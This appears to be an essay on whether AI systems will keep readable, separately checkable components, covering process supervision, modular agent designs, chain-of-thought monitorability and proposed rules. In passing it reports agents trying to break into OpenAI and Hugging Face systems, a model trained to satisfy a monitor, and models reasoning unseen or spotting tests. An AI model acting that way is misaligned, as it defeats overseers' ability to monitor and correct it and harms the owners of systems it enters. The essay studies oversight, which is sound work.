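An engineer can halt the invoice chain between two components only because the components are separate. Keeping them separate takes extra computing and sometimes lowers accuracy, so developers have a lasting reason to merge them. In 2022 and 2023, several writers argued that developers should build AI from readable parts anyway, or would do so because it was convenient. Two well-known essays give reasons to expect such designs to be outcompeted. Since then, models have begun making many of the decisions that surrounding software used to make, but the tools that check proofs, run code and store records have mostly remained separate from the models.

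### The case for readable parts

Writing in 2022 for Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process supervision over outcome supervision. With outcome supervision, developers adjust every part of a system to improve the final result. With process supervision, they divide the task into steps that people understand and train the system to do each step well. For example, if someone asked whether iron supplements would help them, a process-based assistant would clarify the question, search for papers, discard studies that weren't randomised or had a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. A person could check each step without knowing the right answer.

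The argument assumes that people can divide long tasks into short steps that make sense on their own, and can judge a step without seeing the final result. Judging steps this way matters most for tasks like a thirty-year forecast, where nobody can wait for the outcome before training the system. The argument also assumes that capable systems will eventually game whatever outcome measure developers choose. Ought wanted developers to start early because an established architecture is hard to abandon.

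Supervising steps can backfire if the steps only describe the work, as with the model Anwar and colleagues trained to satisfy a monitor. Ought's approach avoids this only if each step produces something the next step has to use.

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) divides work by role. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a schedule and a budget. One powerful model could fill several roles. Drexler thinks a single opaque agent may be fine for narrow, fast tasks such as driving, but not for building a factory or developing a drug, which already require many specialists and some form of auditing. A follow-up, *Role Architectures*, adds that a model with a specific role, set inputs and limited actions only has to behave acceptably in that role, which is easier than behaving well in every situation.

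Drexler's main premise about oversight is that plans will be readable because the components that carry them out have to interpret them. That doesn't follow if engineers train the components together. In Figure's Helix robot, for example, the fast network can use the slow network's vector, but people can't read it. Drexler does say the claim about human readers needs caveats, and suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations.

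*Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (Herd, 2023) predicts that developers will build readable agents without being persuaded to. They will wrap language models in scripts that supply memory, planning and self-checking, because such agents are useful and cheap to experiment with. If the agents do much of their thinking in English, people can give them goals in English and read how they pursue them. Safety would then add little to the cost of development, because the method applies to systems people were going to build anyway.

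Herd also identified three weak points: a model might reason in ways its text doesn't show, the transcripts would be too long for people to read, and developers might replace language with something less readable. The first problem has already appeared in the UK tests where models did mathematics without writing out the steps, and the second in the very long coding traces of the TRAIL benchmark.

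### The case against

Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), from 70 years of AI research, that general methods eventually work best because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build in their own understanding of a task make quick gains and then stall. Others overtake them with methods that improve as computing power grows. In 1997, a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar pattern.

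If the pattern continues, hand-designed steps like those in Ought's assistant are unlikely to last, and neither are fixed lists of concepts. But Sutton names search and learning as two methods that scale. A network that guides a separate search program uses both, so the essay isn't an argument against hybrid systems in general.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, compares AI that only advises people with AI that acts by itself. Part of the argument is economic and uses Amdahl's law. If human review takes a share *p* of the total time, and engineers make everything else *s* times faster, then

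speed-up = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

However fast the AI becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of total time spent on review before the AI gets faster. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the best display took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request. If an agent works for 33 seconds between requests, review takes half the total time, so even an infinitely fast agent could only double the overall speed. If it works for five minutes between requests, the limit is about tenfold.

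Human review may eventually make results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, players were increasingly winning because their human opponents made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square.

The rest of Gwern's argument is about intelligence. A system that chooses its own actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which tools to use. It can always limit itself to giving advice, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a system that can only advise.

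A similar argument favours training parts together. Let *L* be the error that developers want to reduce. Joint training can reach any weights that separate training can, so

lowest *L* over all weights ≤ *L* with separately trained weights

Training may not find the best weights, and the inequality covers only the chosen measure. Ought accepts that joint training almost always scores better on any single measure, but warns that the parts soon lose their separate meanings. The jointly trained bird classifier fits this description, since it identified more species correctly but didn't improve when people corrected its concepts.

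### Who would pay for separate parts?

Gwern's economic argument is strongest against requiring human approval for every action, but a readable interface doesn't require such approval. Software can check a message in milliseconds, and an engineer can read the log afterwards. A company can also reserve human approval for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, which makes *p* smaller.

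Readers of Drexler's proposal objected that it would be too slow and expensive. One of them replied that customers who are accountable for an AI's mistakes would pay for several models to check one another, and guessed that this would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. The point about customers is reasonable, since a bank may pay more for a payment system that it can audit.

The evidence from coding agents is mixed. Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated classifier, so it evidently considers monitoring worth the expense. But it was willing to give up a human checkpoint once most users had stopped reading the prompts carefully.

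Ought suggested that a process-based system could protect itself by rejecting any change that blurred the roles of its parts. A commenter on Ought's post doubted that anyone would build in such a rule, because the system's operators would be under pressure to optimise the final result. The commenter suggested that modular systems could survive for a more practical reason, because the cost of training a general network can be spread over many products. A company that makes robot arms, for example, could combine a general vision network with a general movement network. Google DeepMind's latest robot planner partly supports this, because it can direct any action model that a developer connects to it.

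### Functions that moved into models

*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how developers train models to do what a surrounding system used to do. The table lists the report's four main examples and what remained outside the model.

| Earlier system | What moved into the model | What stayed outside |
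|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, with one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions | AlphaGo Zero does both jobs with one network | The search program |
| Prompts that tell a model to reason step by step | OpenAI's o1 does this without the prompt | Nothing, though o1 still writes its reasoning as text |
| RAG, with a separate retriever | OneGen finds documents and writes answers with one model | The collection of documents |
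| Control vectors, which software adds to a running model to steer it | "Circuit breakers" train the model to interrupt harmful outputs | Nothing |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none and used 4 specialised chips to AlphaGo's 48. These gains don't measure the effect of merging AlphaGo's two networks into one, because the developers also changed other things, including training the new program without human games.

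The last row shows that a more readable interface isn't necessarily safer, because moving a safeguard inside a model can make the safeguard both stronger and harder to inspect. An engineer can switch a control vector off and record when it was on, but can't do that as easily with behaviour trained into the weights. Yet according to Schiestle and Imbrie, circuit breakers, which are trained into the weights, worked better than other prominent safety training methods and made the model only slightly less helpful.

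Tool use has moved in the same direction. ReAct relied on a prompt for it, but newer models learn it in training. Herd was right that people would build these agents, but expected scripts to decide when an agent should stop and think, or try again after a failure. Reasoning models now make many of those decisions themselves.

Schiestle and Imbrie selected examples of functions moving into models, so their report can't show how often this happens. They also describe the reverse, in which engineers built retrieval systems around language models once the models could use information supplied in a prompt. They expect each process to keep leading to the other, since a single model may be more efficient while a system of parts is easier to extend.

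### A chess model with and without search

A chess program shows how much of a search a network can replace. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) presents a transformer trained to play strong chess without searching, though it still depended on search. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network learned from evaluations by Stockfish, which does search, and needed Stockfish to finish some games it was already winning.

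The reason is in how the training data expressed an advantage. If Stockfish puts a player ahead by *c* hundredths of a pawn, the estimated chance of winning is

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368*c*))

A lead equivalent to 15 pawns gives a 99.6% chance of winning, and a lead of 40 pawns gives almost exactly 100%. When several moves all win easily, the network scores them almost the same, so it may move aimlessly without ever giving checkmate. The developers had Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%.

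Schultz and colleagues removed this dependence by also training their model to output the move the engine would choose. They added search back in two ways. In external search, an ordinary program builds a tree, much as in AlphaZero, and uses the model to generate moves, values and the resulting positions. In internal search, the model writes out a tree as text and picks a move, all in one reply. In one published example, the model's first choice was wrong without search, but it found the only winning move when it wrote out the search.

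External and internal search both leave a readable tree, but the external tree is better evidence of how the program reached its decision. In external search, ordinary code updates the values and chooses the move, so an engineer can recalculate the result. The code also rejects any reply in the wrong format and never explores that position. In internal search, the model writes both the tree and the final move, and no separate program checks that the move follows from the tree. Either version can be misled by a position that the model describes in the right format but gets wrong.

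This is one of the few cases where researchers tested the same model with and without a separate component. External search with 100 simulations raised the model's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, by 68 points. The expected score against the version without search is

1 / (1 + 10^(−68/400)) ≈ 0.60

The separate part therefore takes the model from an even match to a score of about 60%, but it requires roughly 100 times as many model calls per move. The result doesn't show whether external search beats internal search when both use the same amount of computing.

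Other like-for-like comparisons gave mixed results. CaMeL completed fewer tasks with its label checks on, and the bird classifier was less accurate when researchers trained its concepts separately. Bhat and colleagues found that splitting a task into steps lowered one model's accuracy without checks but raised it with them. No single figure describes the effect of separation on performance, which seems to depend a lot on what engineers do at the interface.

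### Tools that stayed outside

In 2025 and 2026, many of the most capable systems still relied on separate tools. AlphaProof sends each proof step to Lean. A network could learn to predict Lean's verdicts, which would probably save time, but its prediction wouldn't certify a proof.

Code execution is similar. After the training described in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Qwen3 models chose for themselves when to run Python and what to run, but the code still ran outside the model. A model can do some arithmetic in its activations, but an ordinary program does long calculations exactly and with little compute, and an engineer can rerun the code to check the result.

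Other tools hold information that changes after training. A model can't learn today's bank balance in advance, and it can't pay an invoice without contacting a payment service. Even OneGen needs a separate collection of documents, which its owners can update.

These examples fit Sutton's argument fairly well. Lean and Python are general tools that let a model use more computation, whereas a hand-written sequence of reasoning steps prescribes how it reasons. If models continue to absorb the planning and checking that used to happen between model calls, the interfaces that survive will mostly be where the model uses outside tools. A tool call shows overseers the code a model is trying to run or the payment it is trying to make, but it may not show why.

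### Commitments, gates and laws

Gwern and Ought both thought rules could affect which designs succeed. Gwern expected regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of autonomous agents in some places, but not to remove the pressure to use them. Ought hoped that new norms, or laws similar to existing ones on algorithmic transparency, would favour process-based systems.

The mildest proposals leave the choice to developers. Korbak and colleagues ask them to consider how decisions about training and architecture affect monitorability. Because this doesn't commit developers to accepting a weaker model, they can easily agree to it, but the request is hard to enforce. If readable reasoning turns out to be a competitive disadvantage, the companies that protect it will fall behind those that don't.

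Redwood Research proposes architecture reports that would cover latent communication between copies of a model as well as latent reasoning inside one. Covering communication is useful because two agents could each write readable reasoning while exchanging vectors that nobody can read. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns a definition from Google DeepMind researchers into a measure that evaluators could apply.

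The measure indicates how much unwritten reasoning a model could do, not how much it does. GPT-6 Astra is markedly harder to monitor than earlier models, although OpenAI says its computations are only modestly deeper. A limit on depth might therefore stop a switch to fully latent reasoning but not the decline in monitorability that is already under way.

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue to policymakers that monitoring reasoning could become more important to public safety and national security as AI takes on higher-stakes work. In a companion post, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the three explains that the paper concentrates on architectures with no chain of thought at all, which seemed the most worrying route because a model's internal vectors are so hard to interpret.

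A ban on such architectures would be easy to state, but regulators would have to decide where ordinary computation ends and latent reasoning begins. Every transformer does some computation between words, and a looped one does more. A ban could also block a design that researchers later learn to interpret well. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion (neuralese is slang for reasoning in vectors), considers requiring a test instead. A developer could proceed only after showing that it can still oversee the model, using any monitoring or interpretability method that works. If the developer failed because a design change had made the reasoning unreadable, it could undo the change and try again.

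The gate seems better than a ban because it tests for what overseers need, and it would apply however a model became harder to monitor. But someone has to design the test, and models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspect they are being tested. A developer could pass the gate with a method that works on the test cases but fails in ordinary use.

In *Suspicious Minds*, published in Lawfare in November, the lawyers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on accountability grounds that developers must not make AI systems more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinize. They start from that year's incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents spent several days trying to get into computer systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A record of actions can show which systems an agent entered, but investigators may also need its reasoning to find out whether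 it misunderstood its task or knowingly broke the rules.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep, so current law doesn't guarantee that traces will be preserved. A duty to preserve them would be a modest remedy, since it wouldn't restrict anyone's choice of architecture, but it wouldn't make the traces informative.

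Large customers could act without waiting for legislation. A government buying an AI system could require readable messages between components, a complete log and the right to run its own tests. But its contract wouldn't cover a prototype that a developer uses only internally. A supplier could also meet a requirement for written reasoning with text that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, so it would be better for the buyer to ask for a demonstration that editing a message changes what the system does next.
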